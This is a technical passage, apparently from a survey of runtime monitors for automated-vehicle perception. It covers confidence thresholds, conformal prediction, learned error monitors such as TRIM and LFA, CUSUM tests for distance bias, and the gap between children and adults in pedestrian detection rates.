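Every threshold for a low-confidence alarm is a compromise between how many outputs the monitor accepts and how many of those are wrong. The 1,000 illustrative outputs from the calibration example give this curve:

| Alarm if the score is below | Outputs accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 100% | 56% | 0 |
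| 0.4 | 50% | 39% | 140 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 29% | 230 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 23% | 290 |

A better score would separate correct from wrong outputs more sharply, so the error would fall faster as the threshold rises. Temperature scaling doesn't change this curve for sigmoid scores because it keeps the outputs in the same order, but calibration does help engineers choose a point on the curve.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive a rule for this choice from the cost of each mistake. Let λ be the number of ghost objects that engineers would accept to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability p causes 1 − p ghost objects on average. Dropping it causes p missed objects, each as costly as λ ghosts. The detector should therefore keep the box if:

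p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a real object is ten times as harmful as reporting one that isn't there, the detector should keep every box with a probability of at least 0.09. By the same rule, a threshold of 0.7 on calibrated scores makes sense only if a false detection is more than twice as harmful as a miss. Few people would accept that weighting for pedestrians, although tracking software can recover some objects that the detector drops in a single frame.

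The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Taylor and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a separate learned model fitted on BDD100K, a large collection of US driving recordings. When they applied the model to foggy images from another collection, DAWN, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real, so the rule would have dropped some boxes that were worth keeping.

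The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold that triggers it. As with the overturned truck, it is safer to keep a low-scoring box and mark it as doubtful than to delete it from the object list.

Whatever the threshold, a low-confidence alarm can miss errors because networks are sometimes confidently wrong. In the example, 46 wrong outputs have scores above 0.8 and pass even the strictest alarm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that attackers can even modify an input to make a network fail with high confidence. The alarm also can't flag missed objects, which have no score and don't appear in the table.

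Missed objects are probably the bigger problem. Taylor and colleagues cite a test in which Oksuz and colleagues ran a detector on recordings from a different dataset than its training images. At its operating threshold, 13% of the reported boxes were wrong, but the detector missed 58% of the objects.

### Ensembles, dropout and predicted variance

An ensemble is a group of networks that process the same image. If the networks have learned different things, they will often disagree where one of them is wrong, even if its confidence score is high. An ensemble can also reveal an object that one network misses if another detects it. It can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make.

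Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, so it uses less memory than an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this in operation, runs the same image several times and measures how much the results vary. The runs share most of their learned weights, so they are likely to share their mistakes.

Both methods multiply the computing time by the number of runs, unless the vehicle has enough processors to do the runs in parallel. On Taylor and colleagues' laptop, one pass of a large YOLO detector took about 0.16 seconds. Six passes in a row would take almost a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres. Hardware in an automated vehicle is much faster, but it also runs other networks.

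The extra computing needed to run several networks, or one network several times, may bring no benefit. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a six-member ensemble and six passes with dropout. For the camera detector, the calibration error was 9.1% with the ensemble and 9.5% with dropout, slightly worse than the 8.6% of a single uncorrected network. The ensemble also reduced mean average precision from 38.3% to 33.2%. They attribute this drop to the step that merges the six object lists, which grouped neighbouring small objects such as traffic cones into one.

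The merging step also deleted every object that only one run had reported. This removes ghost objects, but it also discards evidence that the other five runs may have missed a real object. A monitor could keep these objects in a separate list and compare them with radar or lidar data.

A network can also learn to predict the variance of its own position estimates, in the same pass and at little extra cost. For each coordinate, training minimises:

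(error)² / (2 × variance) + ln(variance) / 2

If the position is wrong by 2 metres, the penalty is 2.0 for a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre, 1.2 for 2 metres and 1.5 for 4 metres. The penalty is lowest on average when the predicted standard deviation matches the network's typical error, because the first term becomes large if the prediction is too small and the second becomes large if it is too big.

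Beemelmanns and colleagues checked how often the true position lay within the predicted range. For example, about 68% of true positions should lie within one standard deviation. Averaged over all such ranges, the camera detector's predicted variances were off by 4.4 percentage points, or 1.7 after temperature scaling for each class. The ensemble was off by 28.9 points and dropout by 35.9. The scaled variances were still fairly well calibrated on corrupted data, where they were off by 3.8 points.

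These variances are useful for tracking because the normalised innovation test needs the correct measurement variance. A network that predicts a larger variance in rain could prevent many of the false alarms that a fixed value causes. But the evaluation included only correctly detected objects. A ghost object may well have a small predicted variance, and a missed object has none.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

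Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold or a margin that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A variant called conformal risk control can limit missed objects, which the other methods do not do. Engineers run the detector on n labelled images and find the average share of objects missed at each score threshold. They then choose the highest threshold for which:

(n × average miss share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss share

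With 200 images and a permitted share of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.6% of the objects in those images. With only 20 images, the limit is 16%, because a small sample is less reliable. The detector is then guaranteed to miss, on average, no more than 20% of the objects in a new image. This guarantee does not cover any particular image or pedestrian.

The guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning the new image must be like another random draw from the same collection. Using a threshold from daytime images for night driving violates this requirement. Hodge and colleagues use the same example to explain covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. Taylor and colleagues add that weather persists for minutes, so the frames a car encounters are never a random draw from a mixed collection. Extended versions of the guarantee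 add a penalty for the difference between the images used to set the threshold and the new ones, but in practice nobody knows how large that penalty should be.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect with a YOLO detector. A threshold calibrated on clear days in BDD100K was supposed to miss at most 20%, but it missed 28% to 36% at night. In DAWN, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog.

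Calibrating separately for each condition restored the guarantee, but it meant accepting 1.6 to 6.2 ghost objects per image in DAWN and 43 to 117 in the night images of BDD100K. The car's software must also identify the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

Even the lowest threshold can't recover every object, because between 11% and 18% of the objects never received a matching box with a score above 0.001. A permitted share of missed objects below that level is therefore not achievable. A missed object may have had a low-scoring box that the threshold removed, or it may have left no usable trace in the output, and conformal thresholds help only in the first case.

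A car cannot brake for 117 false detections in every frame, but a monitor could use the full list of candidates for cross-checks. A pedestrian candidate with a score of 0.05 is weak evidence on its own, but if the radar also reports an object at the same spot, the car has good reason to slow down.

Conformal methods can also widen boxes and list several possible classes until the result is correct often enough. Taylor and colleagues reproduced one of these methods on COCO, and the total error stayed within its 10% limit in all four configurations. However, two of the configurations produced results that would be of little use to a planner. One listed an average of 67 possible classes per object, and the other listed fewer than one class on average but stretched the boxes by a factor of about 18.

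### Stop-sign scores at the stopping distance

A confidence score also has to become high enough in time for the system to act on it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using stop signs. They ran two YOLO-family detectors and three DETR-based detectors on the same images and set any score below 0.20 to zero. They required the mean of the five scores to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and to stay at or above that level afterward. If one detector finds nothing, the other four scores must average at least 0.94.

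The driving-simulator tests varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and partly hid or altered the sign. The first series had 972 scenarios and the second had 1,056. The tests used a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, based on a speed of 30 mph (48 km/h) on a dry road. In good conditions, the mean score passed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance, and kept rising. The table shows some of the selected failures.

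| Conditions | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Dusk with extreme rain and fog, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
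| Clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |

The ambulance seems to account for most of the delay in the first four cases. It delayed detection to 13.5 metres in perfect weather, and rain, darkness and fog delayed it by only another metre or two. Processing the scores differently can't recover a sign that the camera can't see properly, so the car would have to slow down because its view is blocked.

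On the rainy night, the mean score rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and then recovered. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could make the decision software cancel braking it had already begun. In the case with the tree, the mean passed 0.75 at 19.5 metres and immediately fell again.

The criterion is too lenient in the rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 mph needs 50.7 metres to stop on wet asphalt, but they used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario. A system that barely passes their test in heavy rain could still overshoot the stop line by about 25 metres.

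The 0.75 threshold is also a convention. The researchers chose it because it demands strong agreement and because others use thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, and they say it is not meant as a universal benchmark. They average the scores of different detectors directly, although Mahin and colleagues' results suggest that a score of 0.8 from a DETR model may correspond to a much lower share of correct boxes than the same score from a YOLO model. The simulator's images are not photorealistic and lack the motion blur of a real camera. The cases show how scores can fail but don't measure how often this happens.

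Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car, under human control, towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the mean score stayed above 0.75 from 28 to 12 metres, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. The detectors' scores differed widely at that moment, so a monitor tracking their spread would have raised an alarm.

At 25 mph there was no such warning. From 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors missed the stop sign. The mean score and the spread were both close to zero, as they would be on a road without a stop sign.

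## Learned monitors for errors and missed objects

When all five detectors miss a stop sign, as they did at 25 mph, there may still be evidence of the miss outside the confidence scores, for example in the networks' internal values. Nobody knows in advance what this evidence looks like, so developers train a second model to find it, an approach researchers often call introspection. The second model can use the raw sensor data, the network's internal values, its outputs or a combination of these, according to a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*.

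### Training a model to predict errors

Developers need to train the monitor on labelled recordings that the detector was not trained on, because the detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a detector on 60% of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, froze it and ran it on another 20%. They marked an image as an error if any labelled object had no detected box of the same class with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. They then trained a small network to predict this mark from the detector's internal values and tested it on the remaining 20%. In a vehicle, the small network would run alongside the detector and raise an alarm whenever the predicted probability of an error exceeded a threshold.

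A monitor can only learn to predict what its training label measures. Many earlier monitors predicted a drop in mean average precision, but Keser and Knoll point out that this average can hide a single missed object. Their own label captures a single miss, but it counts one distant missed car the same as five missed pedestrians.

### Monitors that read only outputs

MetaSeg, from *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018), predicts whether each segment in a segmentation map overlaps a real object of the same class at all. A segment is a connected patch of pixels assigned the same class. MetaSeg's inputs are the segment's size, its class and the spread of the scores inside it.

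Suppose the scores for three classes are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 at one pixel and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at another. A common measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.11 for the first pixel and 1.08 for the second. Another measure is the margin between the two highest scores, which is 0.97 for the first pixel and 0.05 for the second.

Scores also spread out along the edges of correctly recognised objects, so *MetaFusion* (2019) measures the interior and the boundary of each segment separately. This separation matters most for small objects, because more of their pixels lie on the edge. The share is 36% in a square 10 pixels wide, compared with 4% in a square 100 pixels wide. A simple average over the segment would therefore make a distant pedestrian look doubtful just because of their small size in the image.

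MetaSeg reached an AUROC of up to 0.92. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*MetaDetect* (2020) applies the same idea to object detectors. Its inputs include the candidate boxes that overlap the reported one, because a real object tends to produce a cluster of candidates that agree. The monitor separated good boxes from bad ones up to 7 percentage points more accurately than the confidence score alone. It also gave high ratings to some boxes that overlapped no labelled object. *MetaDetect* interprets these ratings as a sign that the boxes contain real objects missing from the labels.

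Both methods assess the network's predictions, so they have nothing to assess when it misses an object completely. *MetaFusion* partly addresses this by adjusting the network's scores in favor of rare classes. For example, if a pixel scores 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, the network normally labels it road. If road covers 30% of training pixels and people cover 1%, dividing each score by its class's share gives 3 for road and 10 for person, so the label changes to person. This recovers some missed people but also creates many false detections, which the second model then has to remove. The adjustment can't recover a person whose score was close to zero.

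### Monitors that read internal values

A detector processes an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that indicate how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place. A pedestrian may raise some activations even when they are too indistinct for the detector to draw a box around them, which is the main reason designers use activations to catch missed objects. Activations also reflect conditions in which misses are common, such as darkness and crowding. An alarm based on those conditions is an informed guess that the detector missed something, made without evidence of any particular pedestrian.

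In 2019, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built an alarm that uses a detector's internal values to flag missed traffic signs. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), they made the monitor's input much smaller by reducing each channel of the last layer to its mean, maximum and standard deviation.

In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz et al. argued that raw activations can mislead a monitor, and reported that processing them first reduced missed errors by 14% on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll later compared raw activations with activations whose weakest 75% or 90% were set to zero. Raw activations gave the higher AUROC in three of four tests, so the benefit of this processing is doubtful.

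Keser and Knoll's monitor, LFA, combines four layers and learns how much weight to give each. The table compares its AUROC with that of two simpler monitors, one that uses only confidence scores and one that uses only the last layer.

| Data and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four layers (LFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
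| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Reading activations clearly helps on KITTI, but the case for it is weaker on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting. There, using the last layer works slightly worse than using the confidence scores, and LFA is better than the scores by only 0.007 and 0.016. The confidence scores of the objects a detector finds are apparently a good guide to whether it has missed others.

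LFA also raised alarms on some images without a marked error. Keser and Knoll attribute these alarms to incomplete labels and suggest that the monitor can reveal gaps in perception. But in both their examples the detector had found the unlabelled object, so it had missed nothing and the alarm was false.

### TRIM: activations over several frames

Misses often develop gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that reads activations from several successive frames. It monitors CenterPoint, a lidar object detector, without changing it.

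TRIM can read channels from three places in CenterPoint: an early block (128 channels), a middle block (256) and the neck, a later stage (256). For each channel, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Together, these give 5 × 640 = 3,200 numbers per frame, but the best version omits the neck and uses 1,920. A small network takes these numbers for the current frame and the previous three, and estimates the probability that the detector is currently missing an object.

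Yatbaz and colleagues used nuScenes, where four successive labelled frames span 1.5 seconds. They marked a frame as an error if any labelled road user had no detection of a matching class within 3 metres. They considered only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. They trained the monitor on 560 scenes, tuned it on 140 and tested it on another 150. The test scenes contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 (15%) were errors.

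| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance from error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The last column is the share of error-free frames that trigger an alarm. The confidence check did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest score. The confidence check is a weak baseline, and they did not test TRIM against the earlier published monitors for lidar detectors. The results therefore show that using several frames helps TRIM, but they do not show that it is better than those earlier monitors.

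The gain from using several frames is also small. AUROC rose by 0.018, less than the 0.032 by which the same monitor's score on the tuning scenes exceeded its score on the test scenes. The comparison used the same test scenes for both versions, so it is fairer than this gap suggests. But the version without the neck was also the best of seven layer combinations on those scenes, so 0.704 is probably slightly too high.

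If TRIM were set to catch 95% of the errors, it would flag about 872 of the 918 error frames and raise about 3,870 false alarms. It would raise an alarm on 79% of all frames, and fewer than one in five alarms would be correct. If it were set to catch only half the errors, it would still raise about 1,220 false alarms and 459 correct ones. At either setting, there are too many false alarms for a vehicle to brake or hand over to a driver in response to them.

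Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a version of TRIM with all three layers to predict errors half a second ahead. Its AUROC was 0.697, about the same as for the current frame (0.692). At 2.5 seconds ahead, it was 0.668. Part of this performance may come from errors that persist, because an object the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later.

The monitor adds very little computing time. The network that processes the four frames takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, 0.052 milliseconds more than the single-frame version. Calculating the statistics adds less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card. Neither figure includes copying the activations out of the detector, which could take longer on a vehicle's computer.

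### Unfamiliar places, weather and images

The main objection to all these monitors is that they learn from known errors, but a vehicle needs them most in situations nobody has recorded. Such a situation may change the activations in ways the monitor was not trained to associate with errors.

In their per-frame experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained a detector and its monitor on one dataset and tested both on another. KITTI was recorded in and around one German city, and BDD100K in the United States. When training and test images came from the same dataset, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. It was 0.83 to 0.86 after training on KITTI and testing on BDD100K, but only 0.59 to 0.70 after training on BDD100K and testing on KITTI. This is surprising, because BDD100K is more varied and should have prepared the monitor better. Varied training data evidently does not guarantee that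 a monitor will work well on a new dataset.

A high detection rate in a new place can also be misleading. In the worst case (AUROC 0.587), the monitor flagged 81% of the poor frames, more than on familiar data. Together, these two figures imply that it also flagged at least 28% of the good frames.

In a second experiment in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset, trained the monitor on the detector's errors on a second, and tested both on a third. The results were much better, with AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. The monitor had learned what the detector's errors look like outside the detector's own training data, and the value of training on such errors is probably the most useful lesson for anyone building a monitor. The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per run, compared with 28 for the detector.

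These results call for some caution. The monitor predicted whether mean average precision over ten frames would fall below 0.4, which is much easier than detecting one missed pedestrian. Training also included artificial fog, snow and rain. The reported figures for one configuration contradict each other, with the monitor catching 95.3% of the drops at a 5% false alarm rate but requiring a 10.9% rate to catch 95%.

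A newer approach adds a second network with broader training. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the activations of a YOLOv8 detector with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. The monitor converts each source into a list of 64 numbers, which it treats as a direction in space. Training brings the two directions together on images where the detector finds every person and moves them apart where it misses someone. The monitor accepts an image if the angle between them is below about 33 degrees. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so an unfamiliar image should in theory trigger an alarm by default.

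Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the error-free images in a familiar validation set would trigger a false alarm. They then measured the share of people detected in the images the monitor accepted.

| Test images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (COCO) | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar types | 29.1% | 34.2% |

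On familiar images, the monitor removed more than half of the misses by rejecting the images that contained them. In bad weather it removed only about 16% of misses, and the detector still missed 29% of the people in the accepted images. The six unfamiliar image types include cartoons and tattoos, which matter little for driving, but the weather result is relevant and disappointing. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on both familiar and new images, but their results contradict this.

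Other monitors are not trained on errors. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that stores the activation patterns from correct decisions and flags any pattern too different from them. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, measured the distance between new and familiar activations in a driving simulator and found that object detection generally got worse as the distance grew. These monitors detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested three such methods on familiar images and found AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.93 for their own monitor.

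It is still unclear whether lidar monitors work across datasets. Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM with one dataset and one detector, and they leave other datasets to future work. A lidar with more beams or a different mounting height would change the detector's activations even on the same street.

### Checking one network with another

A safety engineer can read a range check, see why it raised an alarm and test it at its limits. The best version of TRIM, however, has 418,817 learned parameters, and no one can work out from them which missed pedestrians it will catch. TRIM also has no proof like the one available for geometric obstacle detection. The only evidence for it is the number of errors it caught in recordings, and that kind of evidence was insufficient for the detector it monitors.

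The monitor also depends on the network it checks. If glare removes a pedestrian from the image, she will be missing from the network's activations too, and the monitor can respond only to the glare. A separate network such as DINO reduces this dependence but still receives the same image. It must also run in full alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay this adds. They warn that an attacker could design an image to fool both networks.

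Monitors that read a detector's activations are also harder to maintain. Retraining the detector changes what its activations mean, so every update requires new error labels, a new monitor and new tests. A monitor that reads only outputs is less sensitive to such changes, though the new detector may still make different mistakes. As the detector improves, developers also have fewer errors to train a monitor on.

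Limiting what the monitor can do is more sensible than adding a third network to check it, which would repeat the problem. The monitor's alarm may make the vehicle more cautious, for example by increasing the distance to the car ahead or making the software consider candidate boxes it would normally discard. The absence of an alarm should never cancel a warning from radar or a plausibility check, or permit a higher speed. With these limits, a monitor that fails silently leaves the vehicle no less safe than it would be without one, provided engineers have not relaxed other checks because of it. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise describe TRIM as a lightweight addition to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

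Learned monitors are probably most useful offline. False alarms do far less harm when the monitor only selects recordings for people to examine, and even a monitor with a modest AUROC can save many hours of searching for missed objects. Frequent alarms across a fleet can also indicate that traffic has drifted from the training data and that the detector needs an update. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* proposed this use in 2018.

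## Detecting systematic bias in outputs

Suppose a network places vans 1.5 metres too far away on average. Each report can still pass the pinhole check, fit a smooth track and have a high confidence score, so the offset shows only in an average over many comparisons with a reference.

At 50 km/h, an offset of 1.5 metres in this direction delays braking by about a tenth of a second, and the same error affects any check on the planned path that uses the same object list. Hodge and colleagues mention causes such as sensor mountings that degrade over time and software modules that assume different units. With the camera from the earlier examples (focal length 1,200 pixels, 1.4 metres above the road), a tilt of a tenth of a degree moves the image by about 2 pixels. Software that calculates distance from the point where an object touches the road would then place an object 40 metres away at 42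 metres, but one 20 metres away at 20.5 metres. Engineers should therefore average the errors separately for near and distant objects.

### References that reveal an offset

The most direct reference is a second sensor, such as a lidar. The monitor matches the objects in the two sensors' lists and, for each pair, subtracts the lidar's distance from the network's. A positive average difference means that either the network overestimates distance or the lidar underestimates it. Deciding which sensor is wrong requires a third source.

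Several harmless differences can look like an offset. A lidar measures the nearest surface of a van, while many networks report its centre, which is 2.5 metres farther away if the van is 5 metres long. If the network's object list is a tenth of a second older than its timestamp, stationary objects ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h appear 1.4 metres too far away. This timing effect disappears when the car stops, so comparing the average error at different speeds separates it from a true offset.

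The matching step can also hide part of an offset. If the monitor pairs only objects less than 5 metres apart, it discards the largest errors, most of which are in the same direction as the offset. With a true offset of 1.5 metres and scatter with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the remaining pairs have an average error of only 0.9 metres.

Mapped landmarks are a second reference. The monitor calculates the distance from the car to a sign or lamp post on the map and compares it with the network's distance. An error in the car's own position affects these comparisons in a recognisable pattern. If the car believes it is 1 metre further forward than it is, signs ahead appear 1 metre too far away and signs behind appear 1 metre too near. An offset in the network's distances makes both appear too far away or both too near. The comparison is circular if the car uses the same detections to find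 its position on the map. Checking landmarks also does not test whether the network places vans or pedestrians correctly.

A car can also check for bias by measuring the distance to the same stationary object twice. Suppose the network reports every distance 8% too long. It places a parked van 60 metres away at 64.8 metres. After the car has driven 50 metres towards the van, measured by its wheel sensors, the network reports 10.8 metres. The reported distance has fallen by 54 metres, 4 metres more than the car drove, so the network is overestimating distance.

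This method detects errors that grow with distance but not a constant offset. If a network adds 1.5 metres to every distance, it outputs 61.5 metres and then 11.5 metres, and the difference still matches the 50 metres driven. Detecting that offset requires a close measurement from another source, such as an ultrasonic parking sensor. The wheel sensors also need calibration, because tyres that are 1% smaller than assumed add half a metre to a measured distance of 50 metres.

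### Adding up the differences

How many comparisons does it take to detect an offset? If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a test on their average needs:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × noise / offset)²

Here z₁ depends on the permitted false-alarm rate and z₂ on the required chance of detection. For a one-sided test with 0.1% false alarms and 90% detection, z₁ is 3.09 and z₂ is 1.28. With an offset of 1.5 metres and noise of 3 metres, the test needs about 77 measurements. Halving the offset to 0.75 metres raises the number to about 306. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

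A test on a fixed number of measurements gives its result only at the end. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates after each one:

new sum = max(0, old sum + difference − allowance)

The difference is the network's distance minus the reference distance. Engineers usually set the allowance to half the offset they want to detect, so an offset of 1.5 metres gives an allowance of 0.75 metres. Without an offset, the sum falls by 0.75 metres per measurement on average and stays close to zero. With an offset of 1.5 metres, it rises by 0.75 metres per measurement on average until it crosses the alarm threshold.

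| Measurement | Difference | Minus the allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 | −1.5 m | −2.25 m | 0 m |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | −0.25 m | 3.5 m |
| 5 | 3.0 m | 2.25 m | 5.75 m |

After the second measurement the sum would be minus 1 metre, so the formula resets it to zero. This reset matters when a car has worked well for a year and then develops a fault. An average over the whole year would barely change, whereas in the CUSUM the good months do not offset the new errors.

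With a threshold of 52 metres, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 80,000 measurements, about the same rate as the fixed test. The sum then takes an average of about 340 measurements to detect an offset of 0.75 metres, about 66 for 1.5 metres and about 24 for 3 metres. The formula detects only distances that are too long, so the monitor runs a second sum with the opposite sign to detect distances that are too short.

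### Why successive frames count for less

At 30 frames per second, a camera delivers 77 measurements of one van in under three seconds. The measurements are far from independent, because the van has the same shape, colour and lighting in every frame. If the network places this van 3 metres too far away in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next.

Suppose half the variance of the error comes from the individual van and the other half is fresh in each frame. A hundred frames of that van are then worth only about two independent measurements:

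100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 1.98

The monitor would need about 39 different vans, each tracked for a hundred frames, to match 77 independent measurements. It would need more if all the vans appeared on the same road in the same low sun.

Treating frames of the same vehicle as independent causes false alarms. If the network happens to place a van 3 metres too far away, each frame adds 2.25 metres to the CUSUM, which passes the alarm threshold of 52 metres after 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. It is better to average the errors over all frames of one vehicle and add a single value to the CUSUM. The alarm then requires data from many vehicles. This delay is acceptable for a fault that develops over weeks but much too long for one that appears suddenly.

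### Changes in how often a class appears

Some monitors only count outputs, with no reference to compare them against. If a network that normally labels 13.5% of its candidates as pedestrians suddenly labels 22% that way, has it become biased?

Suppose 10% of the candidates are really pedestrians, and the detector finds 90% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It then flags 13.5% of all candidates, 9% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. A rise to 22% could mean that the street has twice as many pedestrians, because 90% of 20% plus 5% of 80% is 22%. It could also mean that the number of pedestrians is unchanged and the false-positive rate has risen to 14.4%. In the first case, 82% of the flagged candidates are pedestrians, and in the second, only 41% are. Because the detector flags 22% of candidates in both cases, its outputs alone cannot distinguish between them.

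A count can also stay the same while the detector gets much worse. If the share of pedestrians doubles to 20% and recall falls to 47.5%, the detector still flags 13.5% of the candidates, even though it now misses more than half of the pedestrians.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show what an extra assumption makes possible. Their example is a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It normally finds the disease in 0.1% of patients, and one January the figure jumps to 5%. Their method, black-box shift estimation, calculates the true share of each class from the output counts and the error rates measured before release. With two classes, the equation is:

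true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the 22% in the pedestrian example, this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table showing, for each true class, how often the network outputs each class.

The method rests on three assumptions. Every class that now appears must also have appeared in the labelled data. The network's outputs must differ between classes, or the equation divides by zero. Objects within each class must also look the same as before, so that only the mix of classes changes while recall and the false-positive rate stay constant. This third assumption is the difficult one for driving. If fog or a new style of street furniture has raised the false-positive rate to 14.4%, the method still gives a pedestrian share of 20%, twice the true figure.

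Lipton and colleagues write that the task is impossible without assumptions, and they suggest a way to test this assumption. Engineers reweight the old labelled images so that their mix of classes matches the new estimate, then compare them with the new images. The two sets should look alike if pedestrians have only become more common, so a difference larger than chance would explain means the assumption has failed. The comparison can miss differences that the chosen image features do not capture.

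Detecting a change in frequency takes little data. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change) needs about 144 independent candidates to distinguish a frequency of 22% from one of 13.5%. A car leaving a motorway for a town centre could collect that many within minutes. Most such alarms would be caused by changes in the car's surroundings, so a change in frequency is better treated as a reason to inspect recordings than to brake.

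### Group differences in pedestrian detection

The evidence on unequal error rates comes from labelled recordings. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024, consulted in final draft) defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, make a system perform better or worse "for different objects, people or groups". Under this definition, a rare type of vehicle can also be a disadvantaged group.

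The clearest difference is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images from four test sets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hidden, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The study counted a person as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the true box by more than 0.5. The table shows results for three of the detectors.

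| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

All eight detectors missed a larger share of children than adults. With 591 children, chance could shift a single detector's rate by about 4 points either way, so the gap is real. According to *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), an earlier study by Brandao found the same with older detectors that did not use deep learning. The absolute rates come from research models that are now several years old, and are a poor guide to how a current car with several kinds of sensor would perform.

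The table also shows why a small gap is a poor goal in itself. ALFNet has a smaller gap than Cascade R-CNN, whether measured in points or as a ratio, but it misses twice as many children. A developer could close the gap by making the detector worse for adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are smaller in the image. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they do not compare children with adults whose boxes are the same size. That comparison would help engineers choose a remedy. A higher-resolution camera would help if size explains the whole difference, but otherwise the training data may need more children. Whatever the cause, the car has less room to stop for a child than for an adult who looks equally small, because the child is closer.

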